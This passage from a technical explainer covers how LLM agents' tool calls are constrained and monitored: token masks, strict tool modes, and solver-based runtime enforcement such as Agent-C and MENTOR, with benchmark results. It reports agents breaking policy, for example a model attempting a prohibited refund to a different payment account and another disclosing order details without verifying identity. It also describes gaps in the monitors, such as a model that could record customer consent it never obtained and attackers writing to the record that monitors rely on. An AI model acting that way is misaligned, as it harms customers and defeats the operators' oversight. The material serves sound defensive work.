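A grammar like this one allows plans of any length, such as one that repeatedly summarises a summary. Li, Hua and colleagues therefore let each tool occur only once in a plan. This rules out endless plans but creates dead ends. If a plan still needs a text but has already used every tool that turns an image into text, the remaining tools cannot lead back to the original photograph.

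The program backtracks from dead ends. At every step it saves the state, the stack and the plan so far. When it gets stuck, it returns to the last step with an untried option and rules out the option that failed. There are only finitely many plans, so this search must find a valid one if any exists. Crouse and colleagues' monitor has no such guarantee, because it always returns to the same point with the same options.

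The difference comes from what each program controls. Formal-LLM can safely discard a partial plan because no tool has run yet. A ReAct agent runs its tools as it goes and needs their results to decide what to do next, so backtracking can't undo a refund it has already paid.

On OpenAGI, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with such tools, every plan from Formal-LLM was valid. GPT-4 alone produced valid plans 53% of the time, and 76% with worked examples in its prompt. The gain in quality was smaller, with GPT-4 scoring 0.49 with the automaton and 0.47 with the worked examples, averaged over the types of task. On tasks with text answers, it scored lower with the automaton, at 0.51 against 0.63. The automaton helped most on tasks that need tools with several inputs, where GPT-4 scored 0.29 with it and zero without it.

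Li, Hua and colleagues also tried TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under many constraints. The share of plans that met all the constraints rose from 0.6% with ReAct to 9.2% with their method. The plans followed the automaton, but it didn't cover everything the benchmark checks. These results date from early 2024, and current models would do much better without help, but any model can still fail on parts of the task that the automaton leaves out.

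### How an engine computes a mask

Since 2023, token masks have come to take much less computation, and specialised grammar engines now compute them inside the programs that run models. One such engine, XGrammar, uses a stack to follow a context-free grammar, as Formal-LLM does, because tool calls often contain nested lists, where every opening bracket needs a closing one.

Monitoring is hard to do quickly because, in principle, the engine has to check every token in the vocabulary at every step, and the Llama 3.1 models have about 128,000. Tokens also don't line up with the parts of a grammar. One token may contain a closing quotation mark, a closing bracket and a comma, or only part of a character. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) handles this by following the grammar byte by byte. The engine permits a token if the grammar allows all its bytes, in order, from the current position.

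State labels need the same treatment. After an Observation, the mask must permit every token that starts one of the two permitted labels, including "[" and, if the vocabulary has it, a token such as "[Th". If a token contains the end of a label and the start of the text after it, the engine must check both parts.

Dong and colleagues noticed that the engine can check most tokens in advance. When the model is writing a string inside a tool call, for example, the token "cat" is valid wherever the string occurs. A token made up of a quotation mark and a closing square bracket ends the string and closes a list, so it is valid only if the string is inside a list. The engine has to check the stack to determine that.

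For the grammar of JSON, the data format that most tool calls use, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens depended on the stack in this way. Dong and colleagues cut this number to 120 by working out beforehand what can follow each part of the grammar. The engine stores the results for all the other tokens and checks only these few at run time. It does this while the graphics processor computes the next token's scores, so the model hardly ever has to wait for the mask.

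This preparation is worthwhile if the grammar stays the same, but an agent's tools may change from one request to the next. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 made-up requests, each with a random selection from a pool of 1,908 tools. No two requests had the same grammar, but with 500 tools per request, 96% of the grammar parts had already occurred. The paper's new engine therefore stores verdicts for each part separately, and works out most of them only when the model reaches that part.

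On a set of realistic tool-calling conversations, XGrammar-2 prepared a grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor needed more than 1,000. In a related test, it took about 13 microseconds to produce a mask. Generating a token takes far longer. A model with 8 billion parameters produced 96 tokens per second in the tests, or about one every 10 milliseconds. Constrained tool calls took at most 6% longer than unconstrained ones.

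XGrammar-2 also has a feature that resembles state labels. A developer can register marker strings, each with its own grammar. The model writes freely until it produces a marker. The engine then applies that marker's grammar, after which the model can write freely again. For example, a marker for a weather tool can switch on the grammar for that tool's arguments. Li, Dong and colleagues use this feature to enforce Harmony, OpenAI's response format, in which markers divide a reply into channels such as reasoning and output.

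This feature doesn't enforce the order of steps by default. After each tool call, the model may use any registered marker again, and the engine treats unregistered labels as ordinary text, so a premature "[Answer]" would pass. To enforce the ReAct order, a developer would have to write the sequence of states into the surrounding grammar and exclude forbidden labels from the free text. The components for this exist, and the mask would then prevent the model from generating a wrong label, so no output would need to be cut.

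Li, Dong and colleagues also tested how the constraint affects tool calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. A call is well formed if it fits the schema, which formally describes the tool's arguments, and correct if it is also the right call for the request.

| Model | Well formed, no mask | Correct, no mask | Well formed, mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
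| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 22% | 6% | 100% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41% | 33% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67% | 59% | 100% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 52% | 46% | 100% | 86% |

The mask made every call well formed and greatly increased the number of correct ones, mainly because a malformed call always counts as a failure. The 3-billion-parameter model with a mask did better than the 70-billion-parameter model without one. But between 14% and 67% of the calls made with a mask were still wrong, because a well-formed call can, for example, name the wrong city. All these models date from 2024, and stronger models make fewer formatting errors for a mask to prevent.

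### What providers offer

Providers have removed part of the problem that led Crouse and colleagues to move their monitor outside the model. Developers still can't apply their own mask to a remote model, but they can send a schema and have the provider apply the mask. OpenAI introduced this in August 2024 and reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that its new model matched complex schemas in 100% of test cases with the constraint on, while an older model without it did so in less than 40%. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so the constraint doesn't account for the whole difference.

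Strict tool calls are a standard feature in 2026. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without the constraint, the model may send the word "two", which could crash the tool, while in strict mode it always sends the number 2. Strict mode also guarantees that the model names an existing tool, as the 2023 decoder did in its Action state. xAI applies the constraint to every tool call automatically.

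Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions to the guarantees. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. If the reply reaches its token limit, it may break off. The model may also change the capitalisation of a fixed value, for example by writing "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". A case-sensitive comparison would then reject a correct reply. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* also covers refusals and the token limit.

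Providers also limit the size of the grammar. Anthropic accepts at most 20 strict tools per request, so an agent with hundreds of tools can't use strict mode for all of them at once. Anthropic advises developers to reserve it for the tools where errors do real damage. It also abandons any grammar that takes more than 180 seconds to compile, and each optional argument roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. The first request with a new schema takes longer while the grammar compiles. Anthropic then stores the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but changing the set of tools can mean compiling again.

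The chunk-level monitor also needs the provider to allow prefilling, which means letting the developer write the beginning of the model's reply. The model can then resume from a corrected text that ends in "[". Anthropic doesn't allow prefilling together with its JSON output format, so a developer can't combine the two methods in one reply.

Schemas constrain the form of a single call. To constrain the order of calls, a developer can use `allowed_tools`, a setting in OpenAI's *Function calling* documentation that restricts a request to some of the agent's tools. A program outside the model can keep the state machine, look up the current state before each request, and allow only the tools that the table permits in that state. For example, it can leave out the refund tool until an approval has arrived. The agent already needs a new request after every tool result, so the restriction adds no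 network round trips. Another option forces the model to call one particular tool, much as the monitor supplies a whole label when only one can follow.

The model may also call several tools in a single reply, and the program can't update the list between them. OpenAI lets developers limit each reply to one call. Even then, `allowed_tools` restricts tools only by name. It can block all refunds until an approval arrives, but it can't check that the approval was for the same customer or covered the amount.

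## Rules about earlier calls, arguments and stored data

Suppose an online shop allows refunds only to the payment method that the customer used for the order. The machines described so far follow state labels, tool names or types of input, so they cannot distinguish a refund to the right card from a refund to the wrong one. Adharsh Kamath and colleagues at the University of Illinois built Agent-C for such rules, and described it in December 2025 in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C checks it against the rules using a solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, rather than a transition table.

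### Why a finite list of states falls short

A rule may allow an agent to read a file only after opening that same file. A finite-state machine that enforces this rule for one file needs two states, one for before the agent opens the file and one for after. Two files need four states, since the agent may have opened neither, either one or both. In general, *n* files need 2ⁿ states, so twenty files need 1,048,576, because for any two different sets of opened files there is a file that the agent may read in one case but not in the other. A file name can be any string, so no finite-state machine can enforce the rule for every possible file.

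The refund rule poses a different problem because the trace may not contain the information needed to enforce it. The customer may have paid weeks ago, and only the shop's database records how they paid. A developer could in principle give every combination of order and payment method its own label, but would have to rebuild the machine after each purchase.

One way around this is to do the comparison outside the state machine. Xiao and colleagues compute a yes-or-no condition for each call, such as whether an argument equals a value stored earlier in the session, and pass only the results to their state machine. The refund rule doesn't need a state machine, because it doesn't depend on the order of steps. For a similar rule about cancelled orders, *interwhen* (2026) uses an LLM to write an ordinary function that compares the target of the refund with the source of the payment. The software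 runs this function before the cancellation tool.

Other rules depend on both stored data and earlier calls. Kamath and colleagues took such rules from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an LLM plays a customer and the agent handles the customer's request under a written policy. Its retail agent must confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else, and may help only with that customer's orders. Enforcing these rules requires the result of the earlier identity check, the order number in the new call and the owner's name in the database.

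### The specification language

In Agent-C, each entry in the trace is an event with four parts: the tool, its arguments, its output, and any stored data that the software read just before the call. Developers write rules using five predicates, which they can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about all positions in the trace (∀) or at least one position (∃). In the table, $T_t$ is the tool at position $t$, $A$ and $B$ are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on the data in the events.

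| Predicate | Translation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(*A*, φ) | $\forall t:\ T_t = A \Rightarrow \varphi$ | No deletion may name the path "/root" |
| Exists(*A*, φ) | $\exists t:\ T_t = A \wedge \varphi$ | The agent must create resource "456" at some point |
| Before(*A*, φ, *B*, ψ) | $\forall t:\ (T_t = A \wedge \varphi) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ (T_{t'} = B \wedge \psi)$ | Before reading a file, the agent must have opened that file |
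| After(*A*, φ, *B*, ψ) | $\forall t:\ (T_t = A \wedge \varphi) \Rightarrow \exists t' > t:\ (T_{t'} = B \wedge \psi)$ | After opening a file, the agent must close that file |
| Seq(*A*, φ, *B*, ψ) | $\exists t < t':\ T_t = A \wedge \varphi \wedge T_{t'} = B \wedge \psi$ | The agent must use resource "123" and later dispose of it |

The condition ψ can compare the two events, for instance by requiring that both refer to the same file. The order of the arguments in Before is easy to misread, because the tool named first can be called only after the other.

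Forall and Before express safety properties, while Exists, After and Seq express progress properties. An agent that never calls *A* satisfies Before, but Seq requires both calls. Putting "not" in front of Seq forbids a sequence.

One matching earlier event satisfies a Before rule for any number of later calls, so one approval for an order would cover two refunds on it. To prevent this, a developer can add a negated Seq that forbids a refund followed by another on the same order.

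Kamath and colleagues also warn about chains of Before rules. Suppose a refund requires an approval that comes after an identity check. Two Before rules would forbid more than the developer intended, because the agent could never request an approval without an earlier identity check, even in a run with no refund. The language also lacks "next", so a rule can't require one call to follow another immediately.

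Tool developers supply read-only functions for accessing stored data. The prompt that explains the retail rules lists eleven of them, including functions that return an order's owner, return its status, and compare a payment method with the one on the order. Agent-C works out from the specification which functions each tool needs and runs them whenever the model proposes a call to that tool.

With these functions, the refund rule fits on one line. The payment method must match the one on the order, or its ID must contain the text "gift_card". The gift card test is looser than the shop's policy, which allows only an existing gift card. An invented gift card ID would pass, so the refund tool itself would have to reject it.

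### What the solver decides

Let $[\tau]$ be a formula that lists the events so far, including the proposed call, and let $\Psi$ be the specification. Agent-C could require that the events so far guarantee compliance, but this would be too strict, since an agent that has done nothing wrong can still break a rule later. It therefore blocks a call only if the events so far guarantee a violation, which means that

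$$[\tau] \Rightarrow \neg \Psi$$

holds in every possible case. This implication fails exactly when $[\tau]$ and $\Psi$ are both true. So the solver only has to determine whether

$$[\tau] \wedge \Psi$$

can be true, or in other words whether the run has some continuation that satisfies all the rules. In the terms of Xiao and colleagues' four verdicts, Agent-C blocks permanent violations and tolerates temporary ones. Two more formulas restrict the continuations to runs that end. They require an end event at some position, and the same end event at every position after it.

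The solver is Z3, which handles logic together with numbers and text and reuses its earlier work as the trace grows. Some formulas of this kind are too hard for any solver, so Kamath and colleagues limited Z3 to two minutes per check. Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds that the formula can be true, so a timeout blocks the call. This preserves the guarantee but may stop a legitimate action.

### A lookup without an identity check

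In one τ-bench task, a customer called Aarav Anderson, who gives his name and zip code, wants to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. The rule for looking up an order, slightly simplified, is

$$\forall t:\ T_t = \text{lookup} \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ (T_{t'} = \text{identify} \wedge \text{output}_{t'} = \text{owner}_t)$$

where $\text{owner}_t$ is the owner of the order in the lookup, which Agent-C reads from the database. If the identity check fails, its output is an error message, which can't equal the owner's ID.

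| Proposed call | Position | Solver's result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order #W4316152 | 0 | Unsatisfiable: the rule needs an identity check at an earlier position, and there is none | Agent-C discards the tokens of the call |
| Identify Aarav Anderson, 19031 | 0 | Satisfiable: the rule doesn't restrict this tool | The tool runs and returns Aarav's user ID |
| Look up order #W4316152 | 1 | Satisfiable: the check at position 0 returned the owner's ID | The tool runs and returns the order |

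If the model looks up an order before checking the customer's identity, nothing it does later can correct the violation, because any check would come after the lookup. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, proposed the lookup first. After Agent-C rejected the call, the model identified the customer and completed the exchange. Under DynaGuard, in which a second LLM judges each call, the same model looked up the order without an identity check and disclosed its contents.

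In another task, Sophia Hernandez identifies herself correctly and asks to return a laptop from an order that belongs to Ethan Thomas. The identity check comes before the lookup, so a machine that reads only tool names would let the lookup pass, but Agent-C blocks it because the two user IDs in the formula differ. Under AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules when an agent proposes an action, the model requested the details of Ethan's order.

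### Backtracking and reprompting

How Agent-C replaces a rejected call depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, which runs on the developer's own computers, it can control the generation of the call:

1. The model generates the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C checks whether the run may end there.
2. The model generates the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, such as a word where the tool needs a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model tries again.
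3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads the stored data and runs the solver.
4. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the tool's name and the model chooses again.

The solver therefore acts only on complete calls, and only the type check interrupts a call partway through. The saving in computation comes from step 4, because the model doesn't have to process the context again.

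Kamath and colleagues ran the open-weight models with greedy decoding, so simple retries could get stuck, as they can with Crouse and colleagues' monitor. Agent-C avoids this with a penalty that makes the rejected text less likely on the next attempt. It builds on *IterGen* (2024), a framework for moving back and forth through generated text. *IterGen* acknowledges that its own penalty can distort the model's choice at the first token. A permitted tool whose name starts with the same token as the rejected one would then also become less likely.

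A token mask would avoid the need for a penalty, but it has to exclude forbidden calls before the model finishes writing them. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool names by masking any token that can lead only to tools that are forbidden whatever their arguments. It also raises the probability of tokens that lead to a useful next call. The mask treats each argument separately, so it can allow a forbidden combination of individually permitted values. *MENTOR* therefore also checks the complete call.

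With closed models, Agent-C has to use reprompting. It sends the whole context, receives a complete reply and runs the solver on the call in it. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C discards the reply and sends the context again. In effect, this mode checks actions before they run, without constraining the model's text. Xiao and colleagues list reliance on token-level control as a drawback of Agent-C, but this applies only to the version with backtracking.

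Both versions give up after a fixed number of attempts. Agent-C then adds an error message with possible reasons for the failure to the context, and the model continues from there. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a temperature of zero, so its replies to an unchanged context should be nearly identical. The error message is therefore probably more useful than the retries for this model.

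They compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. The success rates below are safe success rates, which count a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. They call this utility. The token counts are averages per agent invocation.

| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, reprompting | Airline, backtracking | Airline, reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success rate | 42.1% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
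| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| Discarded output tokens | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Conformance was 100% with both methods, so backtracking did not improve it. Backtracking reduced input tokens by 24% on the retail tasks and 40% on the airline tasks, and output tokens by 40% and 54% respectively. The agent also completed more tasks, although the difference on the airline tasks was little more than one task out of 50.

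MENTOR's results are less favourable to token-level control. Anand and colleagues compared their mask with text feedback that tells the agent which rule it broke and suggests a permitted call. They scored each method by the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. On a set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 scored 0% without help, 76% with text feedback and 43% with the mask. On another benchmark, text feedback sometimes helped Llama 3.1 little, while the mask raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. They found text feedback most effective with stronger models, which can act on it.

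### What the soundness theorem covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the specification, it still complies after any tool call that Agent-C returns is added. The proof covers the two places where the algorithm returns a call. The first returns calls that have passed the solver. The second returns the error message, which Agent-C treats as a call to a special tool that no rule mentions.

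The result of a call can't change the verdict either, because rules in the language cannot refer to the output of the call they check. Every run that reaches a safe ending therefore complies with the specification, by induction over the steps.

If the rules in a specification contradict each other, the formula is unsatisfiable even for an empty trace, and Agent-C rejects every call. A developer can detect this by running the solver once before deployment.

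The theorem does not guarantee that a run ends safely. Suppose the agent must close every file it opens, but writes its final answer while a file is open. Agent-C adds the end event, the solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, and the run ends in an error state. Agent-C detects the open file but does not make the model close it. MENTOR does not let the agent finish while such duties remain, unless a limit on the number of calls has been reached.

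Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the stored data. In a real shop, an order may be "pending" when Agent-C reads its status, but the warehouse may ship it before the cancellation runs. The trace would comply with the rule even though the agent had cancelled a shipped order. To prevent this, the cancellation tool would have to check the status itself at the moment it makes the change.

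A more basic limit is that the solver may choose whatever replies make the formula true. Suppose a hotel's agent must return every deposit it takes, and needs a manager's approval to return one. When the agent proposes to take a deposit, the formula is satisfiable, since the manager could approve and the agent could then return the money. If the real manager refuses, the agent can't return the deposit, even though Agent-C accepted every call.

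Anand and colleagues address this by treating the rules as a game between the agent and its environment, in which the environment chooses the tool results. Software computes in advance which calls would leave the agent unable to comply if the tools returned unfavourable results, and MENTOR blocks those calls. In the hotel example, a strict version of this approach would stop the agent from taking any deposits, because a manager can always refuse.

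Xiao and colleagues separate the agent's duties from assumptions about the environment. For example, they may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, their monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. They note that Agent-C does not make this distinction.

Finally, the theorem assumes the contents of the trace are true. The τ-bench policy requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to the database, but the customer's messages aren't tool calls and so don't appear in the trace. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that the model calls to record the customer's approval. A model that calls it without asking the customer still satisfies the rule.

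An attacker may also be able to influence the record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies rules in a related logic that also covers data and time limits. It finds that such rules can distinguish harmful behaviour more precisely, but then rely on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. The lookup rule is less exposed, as long as the identity check and the owner's ID both come from the shop's own database.

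### Results on customer service tasks

Kamath and colleagues used the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, and wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. They ran each experiment three times to average out variation in the customer's behaviour. Their baselines were DynaGuard, AgentSpec and the agent without enforcement, which received the policy only as text. They didn't test DynaGuard or AgentSpec with the closed models, on the grounds that neither can guarantee conformance.

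The table gives conformance, followed by the safe success rate, on the ordinary tasks:

| Model and tasks | Agent-C | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | No enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 100%, 53.31% | 84.06%, 37.39% | 77.10%, 9.57% | 37.69%, 25.52% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 100%, 35.83% | 79.33%, 38.67% | 69.39%, 17.01% | 35.33%, 17.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 100%, 80.46% | Not tested | Not tested | 93.04%, 76.52% |
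| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 100%, 43.54% | Not tested | Not tested | 70.00%, 42.00% |
| GPT-5, retail | 100%, 73.62% | Not tested | Not tested | 91.88%, 71.01% |
| GPT-5, airline | 100%, 42.84% | Not tested | Not tested | 71.33%, 38.00% |

Qwen3-32B benefited most. Its safe success rate on the retail tasks more than doubled, a gain of about 32 tasks out of 115. Part of this gain follows from the definition, because a run that breaks a rule can't count as a safe success. Without enforcement, only 37.69% of runs followed the rules, so the safe success rate could not have been higher than that. Agent-C removed this limit, and the model then completed tasks that it had previously failed by breaking a rule.

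On the airline tasks, AgentSpec beat Agent-C by 2.84 points with the same model, even though the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs. The gap is between one and two tasks out of 50, so it may be due to chance. Agent-C did better with the two smaller Qwen3 models, by about one point with the 14-billion-parameter model and by 13 points with the 8-billion-parameter model.

The closed models gained much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 3.94 points on the retail tasks and 1.54 points on the airline tasks, where the gain is equivalent to less than one task. GPT-5 improved by 2.61 and 4.84 points. These gains are still welcome, since a stricter check could easily have reduced the number of completed tasks. But they came from reprompting, so they are evidence for checking calls with a solver and provide little evidence about control over decoding.

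The systems differ more on the adversarial tasks. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in only 4 of the 17 retail cases, and in 5 it carried out the harmful request. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The model tried to make the refund although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the customer to a human.

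GPT-5 had a lower harm rate, about 4% on the retail cases and 2% on the airline cases. Agent-C reduced the harm rate to zero for every model. The two closed models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the gaps may be smaller today.

Enforcement also increased the average time per task with Qwen3-32B across both domains, from 333 seconds to 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C (44% more) and 494 with DynaGuard. Agent-C needed only about 2 gigabytes more graphics memory than the agent without enforcement, while DynaGuard needed almost 14 gigabytes more because it runs a second model.

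The relative slowdown was larger for the smaller models. On the retail tasks, the time per task rose from 130 to 272 seconds with 14 billion parameters and from 149 to 331 seconds with 8 billion. A developer who uses a small model to save time therefore loses much of the saving.

### How much a score of 100% tells

Kamath and colleagues measure conformance by checking the finished trace against the rules that Agent-C enforces. If the software works as the theorem requires, every run that ends safely must score 100%. The score is therefore mainly a test of the implementation and doesn't show whether the rules capture the policy.

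The rules do not cover every requirement in the retail policy. The policy prohibits invented information and subjective recommendations, which appear only in the agent's text. It also forbids exchanging an item for a different type of product, such as a shirt for a shoe. None of the eleven functions for reading stored data compares product types, and `items_exchangeable` only checks that the numbers of old and new items match. Such an exchange could therefore pass the solver and go through unless the exchange tool itself refuses it.

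The same problem arises with other systems. *Soteria* (2026) combines verified plans with checks at run time, and its tests include a newer version of the same retail and airline tasks. Formalising each benchmark's policy took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated rules. An audit of the results still found wrong and missing rules, which the researchers then corrected.

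*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a solver, which checks the recorded trace before each call runs. Its rules can follow a particular result from one call to the next. For example, a self-driving system must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it to detect moving objects. Validating the final output doesn't satisfy this rule, even if the tool that does it has the right name. Tests against an outside standard give lower scores. On 152 runs with labelled violations, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

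Anand and colleagues used their benchmarks' own evaluators. On the airline tasks, MENTOR raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five runs from 34% to 61%. This measure is stricter than Agent-C's because one failed run in five counts against the agent, and so does failing to finish the task. They observed that agents under the competing guardrails often kept repeating a blocked call because the guardrails rejected calls without indicating a permitted next step.

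The version of the Agent-C paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations reports the same perfect conformance, but lower average safe success rates than the December 2025 abstract. In its abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improves from 66.1% to 69.3% and GPT-5 from 61.0% to 64.3%, which matches the table above when each task counts equally. The December 2025 figures, 71.8% to 75.2% and 66.1% to 70.6% respectively, don't match the table when averaged this way.

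No independent replication of Agent-C appears to have come out by December 2026. The Soteria and MENTOR experiments use AgentSpec as a baseline, but not Agent-C.

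## The case for writing the scaffold in code

Agent-C uses a solver and a set of read-only functions to stop a refund to the wrong card. A developer who controls the refund tool can get the same protection from one `if` statement inside it. The statement compares the payment method with the one on the order and returns an error if they differ. Many developers write the agent's whole scaffold this way, as an ordinary program, with the languages and debuggers they already use for other software.

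In 2026, "harness" became a common word for a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the popularity of the slogan "Agent = Model + Harness" to articles by Trivedy at LangChain, a company that makes agent frameworks.

### What a scaffold does besides ordering steps

A formula over an agent's steps covers only a small part of a scaffold's work. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven parts: the agent loop, tool design, context, files, memory, validation and stopping, permissions, default settings, logging, recovery from errors, and budgets. Crouse and colleagues' formula determines the order of steps in the loop and, in part, when the loop stops. Even in their framework, ordinary code does the rest, including calling the model, splitting its text and running the tools.

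LangChain's co-founder Harrison Chase argues in *How to think about agent frameworks* (2025) that context is the hardest part of building an agent. He says agents fail either because the model isn't good enough or because its context is wrong or incomplete, and that in practice the problem is very often the context. Code gives a developer full control over the context, so a scaffold can drop an old search result, replace a long one with a summary, or give each step its own instructions.

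Code also handles failures outside the model. If a search service times out, a few lines of code can retry the request after a delay or switch to another service. A developer can also redesign a tool to make a mistake impossible. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent that used relative file paths and got them wrong after moving to another folder. Its developers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the model then used it without errors.

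When something goes wrong, a developer can step through the program line by line. Newer systems extend this kind of debugging to whole runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Shepherd, which represents agents as Python functions so a program can roll back a run, change it and resume it.

Anthropic reports that the most successful of the dozens of teams it worked with used simple patterns rather than complex frameworks. It advises developers to start by calling the model directly, because frameworks can hide the prompts and replies needed for debugging. This advice is based on experience with customers, not a controlled comparison.

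### One ReAct agent, written twice

Here is a ReAct agent as a hand-written loop in Python:

```python
text = instructions + "[Question] " + question
for turn in range(7):
    reply = model(text, stop="[Observation]")
    text += reply
    if "[Answer]" in reply:
        return reply.split("[Answer]")[1]
    tool, argument = read_action(reply)
    text += "[Observation] " + tools[tool](argument)
return "No answer found"
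```

The function `read_action` finds the name of the tool and its input in the model's reply. The same agent as a specification looks like this:

```
states:     Question, Thought, Action, Action-Input,
            Observation (text from a tool),
            Final-Thought, Answer
behaviour:  next(Question,
                 until(next(Thought, Action, Action-Input, Observation),
                       Final-Thought),
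                 Answer)
```

The loop and the specification both need a prompt with instructions and a set of tools. Beyond these, the loop needs only `read_action`, whereas the specification needs a framework to compile and enforce it.

| | Loop | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the order of steps? | The model, guided by the prompt; the code only adds tool results and ends the run | The state machine; the model chooses where it permits several steps |
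| Where is the rule? | Mostly in the wording of the prompt | In the formula |
| How can a developer check it without running the model? | By reading the code and testing it with prepared replies | By compiling it and running traces or prompt examples through the table |
| What happens if the model skips a thought? | The loop carries on | The monitor cuts the text and supplies the label |
| How does a developer limit the number of searches? | By changing the number 7 | By writing out copies of the loop body, or outside the formula |
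| Where does a retry after a time-out go? | Around the tool call | Outside the formula |

The loop and the monitored agent behave identically on the Milhouse run, but they differ when the model departs from the format. For example, the model might write "Search" and "Milhouse" under the right labels, then go straight on to `[Answer]` Richard Nixon. The loop finds an answer in the reply and returns it, although the search never ran. The state machine permits only Observation after Action Input, so the monitor cuts the answer, supplies the label `[Observation]` and runs the search.

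Other errors crash the loop. If the model calls a nonexistent tool such as "Browse", the lookup in `tools` fails and the program stops. A developer can easily fix this by catching the error and adding a message to the context so that the model can try again, but has to anticipate each such error. The state machine rules out every forbidden order of labels at once, though it doesn't check the tool's name unless the developer also restricts the text of the Action state.

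To add a step to the specification, such as a Check in which the model lists the evidence for its answer, the developer declares a new state and inserts its name before Answer in the formula. The prompt also needs a new instruction, or the monitor would force a label that the model has not been told how to use. In the loop, asking for the step in the prompt is usually enough with a good model. To guarantee the step, the code has to look for `[Check]` before it accepts an answer and prompt again if the label is missing. If only expensive orders need a check, the loop needs one more condition, but Crouse and colleagues' language cannot express it.

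A specification is easier than code to analyse before a run. Software can search the machine's finite table and list every order of labels it permits. No algorithm can answer such questions for every program in a general-purpose language. A careful reader can analyse a nine-line scaffold, but production scaffolds are much longer.

Code can also guarantee the order of steps if the program writes the labels itself. It sends the context with `[Thought]` at the end, takes the reply, appends `[Action]`, and so on. Anthropic calls such systems workflows, because predefined code determines their path, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process. The model cannot skip a step, because the program chooses the next one. But each step needs its own request, so the Milhouse run takes eight requests instead of three.

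### LMQL, a program that pauses the model

*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2022) presents LMQL, a language designed to keep this control without the extra requests. An LMQL program mixes Python with prompt text. Where the text contains a name in square brackets, such as `[THOUGHT]`, the model fills the gap and the program stores the result under that name. A separate clause lists constraints on each gap.

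The ReAct program is a loop of up to 1,024 turns. In each turn the model first fills a gap called `MODE`, which the constraint limits to "Tho" or "Act". If the model picks "Tho", it writes a thought. If it picks "Act", it chooses between "Search" and "Finish" and writes the subject. After "Search", the program calls Wikipedia and inserts the result, and after "Finish" the loop ends. The program doesn't require a thought before each action, since the model can pick either mode in every turn. A developer who wants that order can put the thought gap directly before the action gap.

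LMQL turns the constraints into token masks by tracking how each value can still change. For example, one constraint requires a thought to have more than two words. The number of words can only grow, so a one-word thought violates this constraint only temporarily. A thought that reaches a 40-word limit can never get back under it, so that violation is permanent. LMQL blocks a token only if it makes a violation permanent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that the mask never removes a token that could still lead to valid text. The mask may allow a token that leads to a dead end, in which case LMQL has to backtrack.

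They compared the ReAct program with a Python program that generates text in chunks of 30 tokens, searches each chunk for an action and cuts off whatever follows it:

| | Python, in chunks | LMQL |
|---|---|---|
| Times that generation starts | 5 | 1 |
| Tokens generated | 150 | 95 |
| Tokens a provider would bill | 3,404 | 807 |

The Python program has to send the whole prompt again for each of its five chunks, which accounts for most of the difference in the last row. At GPT-3's price at the time, LMQL would have saved 5.2 cents per question.

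Crouse and colleagues object that LMQL halts decoding at every state, which leads to costly reprompting. This applies to remote models, where every pause means a new request. The whole LMQL run in the table needs only one start because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built LMQL into the decoding loop of open models, where a program can pause generation and resume without processing the context again. They noted that OpenAI's interface did not allow this. With a 2,000-token prompt, eight requests for the Milhouse run send 16,000 prompt tokens in total, against 6,000 for three requests.

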